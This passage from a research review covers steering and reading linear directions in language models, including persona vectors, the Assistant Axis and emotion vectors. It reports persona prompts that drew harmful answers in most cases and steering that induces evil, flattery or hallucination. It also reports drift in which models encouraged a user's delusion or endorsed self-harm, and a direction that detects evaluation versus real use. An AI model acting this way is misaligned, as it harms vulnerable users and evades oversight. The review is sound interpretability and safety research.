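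PCA suits exploration, when there are dozens of traits and no obvious opposite for each. However, the direction of greatest variance may not be the one the researcher cares about. If some roles produce long, formal answers and others short, chatty ones, the first component may reflect formality. The researcher names the component after seeing which concepts lie at each end, so the name is a hypothesis. If the first component accounts for only a small share of the total variance, there may be no dominant axis.

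The sign is also arbitrary, since v and −v fit equally well. *On the Robustness of LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness* (2026) sets the sign with labelled examples, so that a higher score means more of the concept. The sign of a difference of means isn't arbitrary.

Some studies apply PCA to the differences within contrast pairs. Standard PCA first subtracts the mean difference, which can remove the concept direction. Suppose half the pairs differ by (2, 1) and half by (2, −1), and the shared part, (2, 0), is the concept. Subtracting the mean, which is also (2, 0), leaves (0, 1) and (0, −1). The first component is then (0, 1), at a right angle to the concept. *Toward universal steering and monitoring of AI models* (2025) avoids this by multiplying each difference by +1 or −1 at random, which brings the mean close to zero and keeps the shared part in the data.

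### Sparse-autoencoder features

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network that learns to rebuild a model's activations from a large dictionary of directions, using only a few at a time:

f = ReLU(W h + b), h ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …

ReLU sets negative numbers to zero, each f is the strength of one feature, and each d is that feature's direction. Training needs no labels. To find a direction for permission, the researcher looks for a feature that is active on texts with permission and inactive on texts without it, then uses that feature's d.

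One rule for selecting features is SDCV, which *Information-Theoretic Design of Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering* (2026) uses as a baseline. It divides the difference between a feature's mean activations in the two sets by the sum of its variances. A feature with means of 3 and 1 and a variance of 1 in each set scores 2/2 = 1. A feature with means of 0.5 and 0.1 and variances of 0.04 and 0.01 scores 0.4/0.05 = 8. The second feature scores higher partly because of the units. Multiplying a feature's activations by 10 multiplies the numerator by 10 and the denominator by 100, so features with small activations score higher.

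SAEs are most useful when the researcher has no hypothesis yet, or wants to see which features make up a difference of means. They depend on having a dictionary for the right model and layer that contains a feature for the concept. Many methods combine several features. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) tests vectors built from 100 to 1,500 features. Vectors that combine this many features are no easier to interpret than a difference of means.

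### Detection and steering scores

Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) made the broadest comparison of all four methods on both tasks in *AxBench*. They took 500 concepts from published lists of SAE features for two Gemma 2 models, with two and nine billion parameters, and read each model at two layers. Each concept had 144 training texts, half of which contained the concept.

The detection score is AUROC, the probability that a random text with the concept scores higher than a random text without it, so random guessing gives 0.5. To make detection harder, some of the test texts used a word related to the concept in a different sense. For steering, another language model gave each output three ratings from 0 to 2, for whether it contained the concept, followed the instruction and read fluently. The steering score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, which is low if any one rating is low.

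| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0–2) |
|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| First principal component | 0.652 | 0.105 |
| SAE feature, chosen by its published label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE feature, chosen on the training texts | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| ReFT-r1, trained for both tasks at once | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Word counts, without the model's activations | 0.914 | n/a |
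| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |

A good detection score is weak evidence that a direction will steer the model well. The probe detected concepts as well as the difference of means did but steered less than half as well. Choosing SAE features on the training texts raised the detection score from 0.695 to 0.917 but did not improve steering.

A classifier that only counted words, with no access to the model's internals, reached an AUROC of 0.914. Wu and colleagues attribute this to statistical biases in text that language models write. A high readout AUROC on generated text may therefore show only that the two sets use different words, which a word-count baseline can check with little compute.

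Prompting was better at steering than any of the directions. This matters a great deal for controlling a model in practice, but less for understanding how a prompt works.

The ranking may not carry over to persona or tone. Wu and colleagues say that the labels in their source lists tend to be about particular words rather than high-level ideas, which partly explains the poor SAE scores. They also used PCA to find the direction of greatest variation among texts that all contained one concept, which is a different task from comparing many concepts.

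Sadeghi and Becker tested whether probes and steering really favour different directions, in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026). They used truthfulness and sentiment in three open models with 8 to 12 billion parameters, and built a range of directions from the discriminant to the difference of means:

w ∝ (Σ + λI)⁻¹(μ₊ − μ₋)

A small λ gives a direction close to the discriminant, and a very large one gives the difference of means. The strength of each push was set so that all directions disturbed the model's predictions on neutral sentences by the same amount. Otherwise, a direction could have seemed better merely because it disrupted the model more. In 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept, the best direction for steering was closer to the difference of means than the best probe was.

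For sentiment, a direction partway along the range steered 27% to 56% more strongly than the difference of means. The gain shrank or disappeared when the probing and steering texts matched, so it is a weak reason to give up the simpler method.

A single direction may not be enough for a concept with many values. *MAxBench* (Appapogu, Behrens and colleagues, 2026) compared ten methods on concepts such as animals, countries and days of the week. Its score adds diversity to the three ratings, so a method that makes the model talk only about dogs does badly on animals. In Gemma-3-1B, the single difference of means scored 1.04. Methods, including PCA, that used up to 16 directions around the concept's average activation scored between 1.54 and 1.59. Using random points around that average, without choosing any directions, scored 1.39, although this baseline did much worse in the other three models.

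The test put single directions at a disadvantage because Appapogu and colleagues sampled points centred on zero along each one, so about half the points should have pointed away from the concept. One direction is a reasonable start for permission, which has two values, but representing the whole range of emotions or roles will probably require several.

### Layer

The residual stream usually grows from layer to layer, because every layer adds to it. A raw gap between class means therefore tends to be larger in later layers, even if the classes are no easier to tell apart. Dividing the gap by the within-class standard deviation corrects for this. For example, a gap of 12 with a standard deviation of 10 is a separation of 1.2, which is smaller than the separation of 2 from a gap of 2 with a standard deviation of 1.

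Raw gaps are even less comparable between models. Sadeghi and Becker found that the average within-class variance per coordinate was about 0.01 in Llama and 4,000 to 7,000 in Gemma, so a shift of 1 along a direction would be very large in Llama and negligible in Gemma.

Even a normalised separation only measures how well a direction detects a concept, not how well it steers the model. In Wu and colleagues' results for the smaller Gemma 2 model, the difference of means detected concepts almost equally well at layers 10 and 20 (0.948 and 0.946), but its steering score fell from 0.297 to 0.178. If researchers plan to use the direction in an intervention, they should compare layers with a small steering test, using prompts that won't appear in the main experiment.

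Searches for a candidate direction usually begin in the middle layers of the network. In *Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models*, Jeong (2026) extracted 20 emotion vectors from the 24-layer model SmolLM2-1.7B and measured the average cosine between pairs of them, which is 1 when all the vectors point the same way. The vectors were nearly identical at layer 6 (0.960) and layer 24 (0.930), but more distinct at layer 12 (0.357) and layer 18 (0.407).

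Jeong used a similar rule in a later study, *Shared Emotion Geometry Across Small Language Models* (2026), but the rule is flawed there because Jeong first subtracted the overall mean of the 21 emotions, which makes the vectors add up to zero. If the vectors also have equal lengths, their average cosine is exactly −1/20 at every layer, so differences in this average between layers reflect how unequal the lengths are more than how well the model distinguishes the emotions. Testing on held-out texts avoids this problem.

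### Prompt tokens or response tokens

A researcher can read activations at the last token of the prompt, which show the model's state just before it answers, or over the response, which show its state while it displays the behaviour. For the broken tool, a direction from response tokens could partly represent writing the words "I'll stop", which would make it a poor candidate for the cause of stopping. To test whether the message affects the model's state before it answers, the researcher should at least read activations at the end of the prompt. Response tokens suit traits that show up throughout an answer, such as warmth.

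The choice of which token to read also matters. *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale* (2026) looked for a direction that separates test situations from real use. Reading at a fixed position often gave padding or an end-of-text marker instead of the answer, so for each model the paper located the closing bracket after the chosen option.

Averaging over a response cancels much of the variation between tokens, so two classes can have averages that are far apart and still overlap token by token. Because steering acts on single tokens, a threshold that a researcher sets using averages, for example to decide when to intervene, can misclassify tokens very often.

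### A neutral or a meaningful baseline

A direction always represents a contrast, so it depends on what the researcher subtracts. Suppose one coordinate measures pleasantness and another measures how emotional a text is, with anger at (−2, 3), joy at (2, 3) and neutral text at (0, 0). Subtracting the neutral text leaves the anger and joy vectors unchanged, with a cosine of 5/13 ≈ 0.38. They point partly the same way because both have an emotion coordinate of 3. Subtracting the average of anger and joy instead gives (−2, 0) and (2, 0), with a cosine of −1.

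This may partly explain a result that puzzled Jeong. In the first of the two studies, Jeong subtracted neutral stories and found no negative cosine between opposite emotions in any model. In SmolLM2, for example, the cosine between happy and sad was 0.322. Jeong's own explanation is that activations in these models all lie within a narrow cone.

A direction found by subtracting the opposite concept, such as calm from anger, can't show whether a prompt adds anger or removes calm. Subtracting a neutral baseline is better for testing whether a prompt makes the model represent anger at all. To identify which emotion the model represents, it is better to subtract the average of many emotions. The published set of 171 emotion vectors uses this kind of contrast.

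### Story text or live dialogue

Jeong also compared vectors from stories the model wrote about an emotion with vectors from short passages it read. The vectors from stories were more distinct in all seven models that allowed a comparison. But Jeong used ten stories and only three passages per emotion, and took the vectors from the midpoint of the stories and the end of the passages, so the source of the text may not explain the difference.

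In the later study, Jeong tested whether the two methods agree on which emotions are similar by listing the similarity of every pair of emotions under each method and computing the rank correlation between the lists. It was 0.355 in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.091 in Mistral 7B, which is close to no agreement. When Jeong varied eight details of the story-writing method, such as the number of samples, the layer and the token position, the correlation between versions was only 0.02 or 0.03 in both models. Even storing the weights at lower precision had a large effect, with correlations between the two precisions of 0.527 in Llama and 0.215 in Mistral. Two studies of "the anger direction" in the same model may therefore have found different vectors.

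None of these comparisons covers live dialogue, where most prompt effects occur. The gap matters for probes like Santana and Vico's emotion probes, which they trained on stories and then used on a command-line task. A researcher can extract a direction from stories, but should then test it on labelled dialogue in the same chat format as the main experiment.

### Circularity

Extracting the direction from the experiment's own data makes the test circular. If the researcher subtracts the mean of the 100 calm complaints from the mean of the 100 angry ones, the angry complaints will always score higher on average along the resulting direction, because the gap between the groups equals the length of that difference, which can't be negative.

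The gap can also be huge when there is nothing to find. Take 100 activations of pure noise, with 4,096 independent coordinates of variance 1, and split them at random into two groups of 50. Along the difference of their means, the groups will be about

√(2 × 4096 / 50) = 12.8

standard deviations apart. On fresh noise the gap averages zero. Coordinates in real activations are correlated, which makes the false gap smaller, but the equivalent of 100 independent coordinates would still give √(2 × 100 / 50) = 2 standard deviations.

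Holding back half the complaints removes this error but not the confounds that both halves share. If angry customers mention lawyers, a direction found in one half will also separate the other half, perhaps entirely because of the lawyers. The direction should therefore come from independent material, with other topics, other authors and preferably another format. To find a direction for permission, the researcher could use sentences about leaving meetings, skipping homework and ending phone calls, and then project the broken-tool messages onto it. The evaluation-awareness study took its direction this way, from an existing set of 204 prompts.

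Sadeghi and Becker point out the same weakness in part of their own work. They computed their truthfulness directions from some questions in the TruthfulQA benchmark and tested them on others, so a gain could come from the labels or from a match with the benchmark's style.

Choosing the layer, sign or steering strength on the test prompts can also leak information. A researcher who tries 32 layers on the test prompts and reports the best result has used those prompts as training data. Wu and colleagues chose the strength for each concept on five instructions and scored it on five others.

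### What else a prompt changes

Even a direction from independent material may account for little of what a prompt changes inside the model. Cheng and Kriegeskorte (2026) measured that change directly in *Decomposing how prompting steers behavior*. They gave six open models, three for text and three for images with text, the same items under two prompts. One set of items had 1,920 short stories covering eight emotions and eight topics. Prompt A might ask "What topic is this text about?" and prompt B "What emotion does this text express?" For each layer, they recorded the activation at the last prompt token and looked for a rule that turns the activations under prompt A into those under prompt B.

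They tried five kinds of rule, each more flexible than the last. The simplest adds the same vector to every item:

f(x) = x + b, b = μ_B − μ_A

This b is a difference of means between the two prompts. The next rule can also rotate the activations and rescale them all by one factor, and the third can stretch each axis separately. The fourth, an affine map, can mix coordinates in any linear way, and the fifth is a small neural network. They scored each rule on held-out items by the share of the change it explains:

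R² = 1 − ‖X_B − f(X_A)‖² / ‖X_B − X_A‖²

The constant shift explained the largest share in every group of prompts, especially in early layers. But a constant shift doesn't change the distances between items. If sad and joyful stories were mixed together under the topic prompt, adding b can't separate them by emotion, although the emotion prompt does. Recovering most of that separation required the affine map.

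In one example, they gave an image model a photograph, asked it for the capital of France, and then moved its activation at layer 22 towards its activation for the prompt "How many people are in this image?" With the constant shift, the model answered "two" for all seven photographs shown, so it gave a number that didn't depend on the picture. With rotation and scaling added, it gave answers such as "five", "four" and "zero", most of which matched its answers when they inserted the true activation from the counting prompt.

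These are seven selected examples. When the first prompt asked whether there were any people, the constant shift alone produced several correct counts. Across the experiments, the constant shift changed behaviour, and each more flexible rule brought that behaviour closer to the behaviour under the target prompt.

The size of the change also depended heavily on how different the two prompts were as tasks. Switching from an irrelevant question, such as one about the capital of France, to a question about the text produced the largest change. Switching from "Does this text express joy?" to "Does this text express sadness?", which differ only in the emotion named, produced the smallest. Cheng and Kriegeskorte don't separate the part of the change due to the concept from the rest. But their results suggest that a good deal of the contrast between an emotional prompt and an unrelated one will come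 from the difference in task, and that prompts of the same form are a better source for a direction.

In Llama-3-8B, rules fitted with a paraphrase of the emotion question worked nearly as well as those fitted with the original, except in the earliest layers. But the shift also depends on the texts. When Cheng and Kriegeskorte fitted the rules on the emotional stories and applied them to passages in different writing styles, the constant shift explained much less in the deeper layers.

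A researcher can check how much of a prompt's average shift b lies along a candidate direction v of length 1:

share = (b · v)² / ‖b‖²

If b = (6, 0, 2) and v = (0, 0, 1), the share is 4/40, or 10%. The remaining 90% might reflect length, format or the type of request. The 10% could still account for the whole change in behaviour, because later layers may respond strongly to a small movement along v, or it could account for none of it. Finding out requires changing that component while the model runs.

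## Persona vectors and the Assistant Axis

Much of the work on prompts and character uses either persona vectors, which represent single traits, or the Assistant Axis, which measures distance from the default assistant character. Researchers have measured how far prompts shift a model's activations along these directions, and have also shifted the activations themselves to see what changes.

### From a trait description to a vector

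Runjin Chen, Andy Arditi and colleagues developed persona vectors on two open-weight models, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. (This is not the Chen who traced sycophancy in the helium question.) In their method, which Anthropic's *Persona vectors* (2025) summarises, the researcher supplies only a trait's name and a short description, and an automated pipeline derives the vector. The team focused on evil, sycophancy and hallucination (making up facts), with some experiments on politeness, apathy, humour and optimism.

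A language model first writes pairs of opposed system prompts and a set of questions that might bring out the trait. *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) reused this step with five pairs of prompts per trait. In its example for impoliteness, one prompt tells the model to be harsh and not to soften its language, while the other tells it to stay polite even when giving its true opinion.

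The model under study then answers the questions under both kinds of prompt, and another language model acts as a judge, scoring each answer for the trait from 0 to 100. The scores are needed because models don't always follow the prompt. If some of the "evil" answers were refusals, the vector would partly represent refusing. *Persona Vectors in Games* (2026), which used the method on Qwen 2.5-7B, kept a pair of answers only if the positive one scored at least 50 and the negative one below 50. *Persona Matters* (2026) also required a score of at least 50 for coherence.

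Finally, the researcher averages the activations over the tokens of each remaining answer. The persona vector is the mean activation for the positive answers minus the mean for the negative answers.

Adding the vectors to the activations had the expected effects. The evil vector made the models start to talk about unethical acts, the sycophancy vector made them flatter the user, and the hallucination vector made them invent information. Chen, Arditi and colleagues also trained models on data that gave them a bad trait, then subtracted the trait's vector while the models ran. This weakened the trait but also made the models less capable, so a change in behaviour after subtracting a vector may partly reflect general damage.

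### Predicting the trait before the answer

In the experiment most relevant to prompt effects, which used no steering, Chen, Arditi and colleagues wrote system prompts that ranged from discouraging a trait to encouraging it. They combined these prompts with different questions and measured the projection on the persona vector before the model began its answer. Anthropic reports that, for all three main traits, the projection was high on the prompts that then led the model to show the trait.

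The projection is measured before the model answers, so it can't be picking up the answer's words. It also tests whether the vector transfers, because the vector comes from activations during answers and the projection uses activations from before them. One possible explanation for the transfer is that a persona persists over many tokens, so when the model finishes reading the prompt, it is already in much the same state as when it answers.

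But the projection could be picking up the instruction. Suppose one system prompt asks for flattery and another for bluntness, and the model answers the same number of questions under each. The projections average 8 under the first prompt and 2 under the second, with a standard deviation of 1 within each. The judge's sycophancy scores average 80 and 10, with a standard deviation of 10. Suppose also that, within each prompt, the projection is unrelated to how sycophantic the answer is. Over all the answers, the correlation is still

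r = (3 × 35) / √[(3² + 1²) × (35² + 10²)] = 0.91

where 3 and 35 are half the gaps between the two averages. Anyone who read the system prompts could have predicted the scores equally well. A harder test would compare answers to different questions under one system prompt, or use prompts that change the trait without naming it, as an angry complaint might.

Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn (2025), in *Neural Transparency*, measured how closely the projection follows the instruction. They made persona vectors for eight traits in Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and had Claude Haiku write 25 system prompts for each trait, five at each of five intensity levels. They projected the activation at the last token of each system prompt onto the trait's vector. The R² between the intended level and the projection, where 1 is a perfect linear fit, was 0.73 to 0.90 for empathy, sociality, formality, funniness and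 toxicity, 0.56 to 0.57 for sycophancy and encouragement, and 0.34 for hallucination.

They chose the layer that gave the best average fit on these same prompts, so the figures are probably a little high. They also compared the projection with the prompt's instructions rather than the model's behavior. Shorter prompts with the same meaning gave larger scores, which is another reason to match prompts for length.

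Their study of 80 people who designed chatbots for emotional support has the same gap. The participants' guesses about their chatbots differed from the projections on 11 of 15 traits, and Karny and colleagues conclude that people misjudge how a chatbot will behave. But they treated the projections as the true values and didn't score the chatbots' replies, so the participants may have been right where the two differed.

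### From 275 roles to one axis

To build a persona vector, a researcher must name a trait in advance. Lu and colleagues instead started with many different characters and looked for the main differences between them. They studied Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. With the help of Claude Sonnet 4, they listed 275 roles, from editor and lawyer to ghost and hive, and wrote five system prompts for each. Each model answered 240 questions under every prompt, giving 1,200 responses per role. For the default character, they used the same questions with either no system prompt or one of four instructions such as "Respond as yourself", for another 1,200 responses.

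A judge sorted the role responses into full role-play, partial role-play (the model still says it is an AI but shows some features of the role) and no role-play. For each role, Lu and colleagues averaged the full and partial responses separately, and kept an average only if it came from at least ten responses. One role could therefore produce two vectors, and each model ended up with between 377 and 463 vectors.

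They then ran principal component analysis on these vectors. It took 4 components to account for 70% of the variance between roles in Gemma, 8 in Qwen and 19 in Llama. The first component had characters such as bard, trickster and ghost at one end, and evaluator, reviewer and consultant at the other. Roles had similar positions on it in all three models, with correlations above 0.92 between every pair. The second component was less consistent, with a correlation of 0.89 between Qwen and Llama but below 0.61 between Gemma and either of them.

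The default character lay almost at one end of the first component. On a scale where 0 and 1 mark the most extreme roles, it was 0.03 from the edge, compared with 0.27 to 0.50 on the next nine components. That suggested a simpler definition, which needs no principal components:

a = μ_default − μ_roles

Here μ_default is the mean activation over the default responses, and μ_roles is the mean of the vectors for full role-play. The vector a is the Assistant Axis, and a higher projection onto it means a more assistant-like state.

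The cosine between the axis and the first component was above 0.71 at the middle layer of each model and above 0.60 at every layer. These values are high for a space with thousands of dimensions, but a cosine of 0.71 still means the two directions are about 45 degrees apart, with only half of the axis's squared length along the first component. Lu and colleagues recommend the contrast over the component because the default character isn't always at one end of the component. It wasn't in Llama 3.1 70B, a close relative of one of their three models.

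The axis seems to exist in some form before post-training. When Lu and colleagues ran the instruction-tuned Gemma's responses through the base version, the first component was almost the same (cosine 0.93). They also steered base models towards the assistant end and had them complete sentences such as "My job is to". The models described supportive and professional jobs, such as therapist or consultant, more often and religious purposes less often.

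### Steering along the axis

To test whether steering could control the persona, Lu and colleagues chose 50 roles that resemble the assistant, such as debugger and economist. Without steering, the models usually took on such a role while still saying they were AI systems. Lu and colleagues then asked questions such as "What is your name?" while pushing the activations at a middle layer away from the assistant end of the axis. All three models stopped identifying as AI more often. Qwen tended to invent a human life. As a debugger, for example, it introduced itself as Alex Carter, a developer with over a decade of experience. Gemma more often took on nonhuman characters, and Llama split evenly between human and nonhuman ones. Stronger pushes produced mystical, theatrical prose, especially in Llama and Gemma.

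The same shift along the axis therefore has different results in different models. That makes sense if the axis represents leaving the default character, and something else in the model or the prompt determines which character replaces it.

They also tested prompts that assign a persona willing to help with harmful requests. Across 1,100 combinations of persona and question, the models gave harmful responses 65.3% to 88.5% of the time, compared with 0.5% to 4.5% when they received only the question. Steering towards the assistant end of the axis lowered the rate significantly. In most cases the model still engaged with the question but gave a harmless answer, so the change isn't just a rise in refusals. Steering in the opposite direction raised the rate slightly. The judge model that scored harmfulness agreed with a human on 91.6% of 200 responses.

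### Which conversations cause drift

Lu and colleagues call movement away from the assistant end of the axis during a conversation "persona drift". To study it, they had other models (Kimi K2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5) play users in four kinds of conversation: coding, writing, therapy-like talks and philosophical discussions about AI. Each simulated user held 100 conversations of each kind, with up to 15 turns per conversation. The target models had no system prompt, so they hadn't been asked to play a role.

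The models stayed close to the default in coding and, mostly, in writing, although Gemma drifted somewhat when users wanted a particular creative voice. All three moved well away from it in therapy-like and philosophical conversations, whichever model played the user, and Llama drifted most in philosophy.

A model's position on the Assistant Axis seems to depend more on the latest user message than on where the model was before. One analysis in *The Assistant Axis* used numerical summaries of the meaning of 15,000 user messages to predict the projection of the model's next response onto the axis. The summaries predicted this position well (R² of 0.53 to 0.77) but barely predicted the change from the previous response (R² of 0.10). Much of the drift may therefore reflect conversations becoming more emotional or abstract, rather than a gradual loss of character.

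Requests for checklists, technical explanations and edits kept the projection high. It fell when users made emotional disclosures, pressed the model to reflect on its own workings, demanded that it describe what its experience is like, or asked it to write in a specific voice.

The study measures drift by averaging the projection over the tokens of the response. A response about grief uses different words from one about a database, so some of the fall in the projection could reflect the subject of the conversation more than the model's persona. Comparing calm and emotional versions of the same request would help separate the two, but the experiment doesn't include them.

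*ContextEcho* (2026) found that long sessions in which a model works as a coding agent can change how the model presents itself and the register it writes in. The effect appeared across 23 models from 10 organisations, though its size varied a lot. Compacting the conversation history didn't reliably reset it, but a single reminder of the intended manner largely did. This finding and Lu and colleagues' coding result could both be right, because *ContextEcho* measured behaviour over long sessions, whereas Lu and colleagues measured projections over at most 15 turns. Their short coding conversations are therefore poor evidence about long ones.

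### Drift, harm and capping

Lu and colleagues tested whether a low projection is followed by worse behaviour. They combined the 275 roles with ten harmless questions to make 2,750 opening turns, and followed each with 440 different harmful questions. Lower projections on the first turn went with higher rates of harmful answers on the second, with a correlation of 0.39 to 0.52 in absolute value. The projection therefore accounts for about 15% to 27% of the variation between openings. Models close to the assistant end very rarely gave harmful answers. Further away, the outcome depended on the role: an angel and a demon were about equally far from the default, but the demon produced more harmful answers.

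To test whether preventing the movement would prevent the harm, they used activation capping, which raises any projection below a set floor to that floor and leaves other activations unchanged. They set the floor at the 25th percentile of projections in their collection of default and role-played responses. Capping had to cover several layers at once to have a useful effect. The best settings capped 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80, in the middle or later part of each network.

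In the persona-based tests, capping reduced the rate of harmful responses by nearly 60% in relative terms (Anthropic's summary of the same work gives roughly 50%). From a starting rate between 65.3% and 88.5%, a 60% cut would leave the models giving harmful responses 26% to 35% of the time, still far above the 0.5% to 4.5% they gave without a persona. Capping therefore removed most of the persona's effect on harmful responses, but a good part of it remained.

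Lu and colleagues report no loss of capability on four benchmarks: instruction following (541 problems), general knowledge (1,400), school mathematics (1,000) and emotional intelligence (171). Some settings slightly improved a few scores. The finding of no loss is less certain than it sounds, because they chose the setting by adding up the percentage changes on the four benchmarks, so a gain on one could offset a loss on another. They also chose it using the same evaluations that they report.

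They then replayed several complete conversations with capping, keeping the user's messages the same. In one, a simulated user became convinced that Qwen was awakening, and the uncapped model encouraged the belief even after the user mentioned worried relatives. The capped model hedged and suggested healthier behaviour. In another, uncapped Llama endorsed a distressed user's wish to leave the world behind, while the capped model recognised the distress and suggested contact with other people. These are selected cases, but they are the study's closest test of ordinary persona drift, because the 60% figure comes from prompts that deliberately assign a harmful persona.

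### A trait or a distance

The Assistant Axis can show that a model has left its default character, but not which character it has taken on, such as the angel or the demon. A persona vector for evil should separate those two roles, but it may not register any change when a model becomes a harmless pirate.

The table applies this to three situations. The axis entries follow the results of Lu and colleagues. The persona vector entries are predictions based on how the vectors are made, and the studies described here haven't tested most of them.

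| Situation | Persona vector | Assistant Axis |
|---|---|---|
| A role prompt | The projection rises only if the role has the trait, so the evil vector responds to a demon but not to an angel | The projection falls for both angel and demon, and stays high for a reviewer or consultant |
| An emotional user | It depends on the trait: a rise on the sycophancy vector predicts more agreement with the user's beliefs, and no change on the evil vector predicts no new malice | The projection falls after emotional disclosure, and the model becomes more likely to act as something other than an assistant, such as a companion |
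| A request for self-reflection | A rise on the hallucination vector predicts invented experiences, and a rise on the sycophancy vector predicts claims that suit the user | The projection falls, and the model becomes more likely to describe itself as something other than an AI assistant |

An emotional user might well make a model both warmer and less like its default character. One of the replayed conversations suggests that a model can be warm without leaving that character. When Lu and colleagues capped Qwen's activations, the model still gave emotional support but stopped presenting itself as the user's only companion. Establishing this would take many more conversations, scored separately for warmth and identity.

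Overlap between directions makes them harder to separate. In Qwen, the Assistant Axis points towards traits such as "transparent" and "grounded" and away from traits such as "dramatic" and "subversive". If the cosine between the "dramatic" vector and the axis is −0.4, adding 10 units of that vector lowers the projection on the axis by 4, purely because of the angle between them. A researcher might wrongly conclude from this drop that drama makes the model leave its default character.

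*Many Are My Names* (2026) steers a model with features from a sparse autoencoder and measures how far it moves along an axis similar to the Assistant Axis in later layers. A feature's cosine with the axis produces some movement by itself, so the study corrects for this by fitting a line to the movement that random features produce at different cosines. A feature is interesting if it moves the model further than the line predicts for its cosine.

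### Traits that models express, suppress or resist

Most work on persona vectors covers only a handful of traits, so it is hard to know how typical the successes are. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (Zeng, Emami and Choi, July 2026) is an audit that applied the method to 53 traits in Qwen3-8B and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b. The traits cover clinicians' behaviour (17), general style and personality (19), primary-school teaching (8) and work as an agent (9).

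A judge scored how strongly each model expressed each trait, from 0 to 100, first without steering (the baseline) and then at the highest of five steering strengths. In the audit, a trait counts as natural if its baseline is at least 70 and steering adds no more than 10 points. It counts as steerable if the baseline is lower and steering adds at least 10 points. It counts as intractable if the baseline is low and steering adds little, or if the model won't produce the examples needed to make a vector.

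| Model | Steerable | Natural | Intractable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 28 | 24 | 1 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 18 | 29 | 5, plus evil |

All nine agent traits, such as resourcefulness, were natural in both models. The largest gains came from exaggerated or undesirable styles. Hyperbole gained the most in both models, and impoliteness, hallucination and excessive validation ranked near the top in at least one. A psychologist who hadn't seen the results judged which clinician traits were desirable, and the natural traits matched those judgements in 16 of 17 cases. Zeng, Emami and Choi conclude that models express the traits that training rewarded, and that steering mainly brings out departures from them.

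The scale's upper limit of 100 is a simpler explanation for part of this pattern. A trait with a baseline of 92 can gain at most 8 points, so it will count as natural however strong its vector is. Testing whether a vector controls a natural trait would require subtracting the vector and checking whether the trait weakens, which the audit does not do systematically. In the audit, the baseline score alone also predicts the label for about 90% of traits, but some of that accuracy is expected because the baseline is part of the label's definition.

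The "intractable" label also needs care, because failing to extract a direction is weak evidence that the model has none. Gpt-oss-20b refused to write examples of evil behaviour, so the usual method produced no vector. But a vector from a less restricted version of the model did produce the trait in the original, with an average score of 62 out of 100 and a standard deviation of 44. The largest possible standard deviation for that average is about 49, so most responses must have scored near one extreme or the other.

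The audit added two vectors together for each of the 171 pairs of general traits in Qwen3-8B. The model expressed both traits well in 64 pairs, one trait dominated in 67, and both became much weaker in 40. All 40 failures involved two steerable traits. Each vector was at its maximum strength, so the combined push may have been too large. Still, when a prompt changes several things at once, such as a kind message that conveys both warmth and permission to stop, researchers shouldn't assume that the effects of the directions will add up.

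Zeng, Emami and Choi acknowledge that they didn't compare the persona vectors with random vectors of the same length, or with vectors from shuffled labels. Some of the gains could therefore come from disturbing the model in general. Gpt-oss-20b judged the responses, including its own. Its scores showed similar patterns to GPT-4.1-mini's when both scored a third model on three traits, but that doesn't rule out a bias towards its own writing. The counts are best treated as approximate, since moving the 10-point threshold to 5 or 15 changed up to 10 labels in each model.

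### What is still untested for a single prompt effect

The message about the broken tool made Qwen3.5-4B give up more often, possibly because it shifted the model's persona. The studies of personas make this explanation reasonable, but they don't test it.

The system prompts in the persona-vector experiment openly encouraged or discouraged a trait, while the tool message only reassured the model. The messages that caused drift came from users describing their own distress, but here the user comforted the model. None of the studies measured Qwen3.5-4B, and Lu and colleagues worked only with larger models that weren't using a reasoning mode. The researcher would therefore have to extract new directions for Qwen3.5-4B and measure projections onto them after the message but before the next attempt. The impersonal version of the message would again be a useful comparison.

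Even a clear difference in the projections would not show that the persona prompt changes the answers by moving the model along the axis. Capping comes closest to testing this, because it limits the movement while leaving the persona prompt in place. But it applies the same minimum projection to every prompt, and doesn't restore the value that the same request would have produced without the persona. Pushing a model towards its assistant character might also reduce harmful answers for reasons unrelated to how the persona prompt works. In the shop example, a cap might reduce refunds for calm and angry letters alike, which would not explain the effect of anger.

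The Assistant Axis also can't identify the emotion involved, because grief, affection and fear could all lower the projection by the same amount. A persona vector for warmth describes the model's manner towards the user, not the emotion that the conversation has produced in its activations. Testing whether the tool message has its effect through calm or desperation requires a separate direction for each.

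## Emotion-concept vectors and their replication in open models

In April 2026, Nicholas Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic published vectors for 171 emotion concepts, including calm and desperation, in Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose weights aren't public. They used some of these vectors to change the model's choices. Other researchers have since looked for the same emotion vectors in open-weight models. Most found a similar arrangement of emotions, but there is much less evidence that the vectors affect those models' decisions.

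### From stories to vectors

The team derived the vectors from stories that Claude wrote. For each combination of 171 emotion words and 100 topics, such as a neighbour who wants to install a fence, Claude wrote 12 one-paragraph stories about a character who feels that emotion, for a total of 1,200 stories per emotion and 205,200 overall. The team prompted Claude not to use the emotion word or its direct synonyms, so the stories had to convey the feeling through actions, bodily sensations, dialogue and circumstances.

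The team ran the model on each story and averaged the residual-stream activations from the 50th token on, by which point the emotion should be apparent. The average over all the stories for emotion e is μₑ, and subtracting the mean over all the emotions gives a first version of the vector:

vₑ = μₑ − (μ₁ + μ₂ + … + μ₁₇₁) / 171

Every topic appears equally often under every emotion, so topic details such as the neighbour and the fence largely cancel out. Anything that all emotional stories share also largely cancels out.

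The last step removes variation unrelated to emotion. The team recorded activations on emotionally neutral dialogues, found the principal components that together explain half the variance in those activations, and projected them out of each vector, as with text length in the permission example. This made the readings less noisy from token to token, but the main findings held without it. Most analyses use a layer about two-thirds of the way through the model.

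Neither subtraction removes circumstances that accompany one emotion more than others. A desperate character has usually run out of options, whatever the topic of the story, so the "desperate" vector may partly represent having no options.

### Reading the vectors on new prompts

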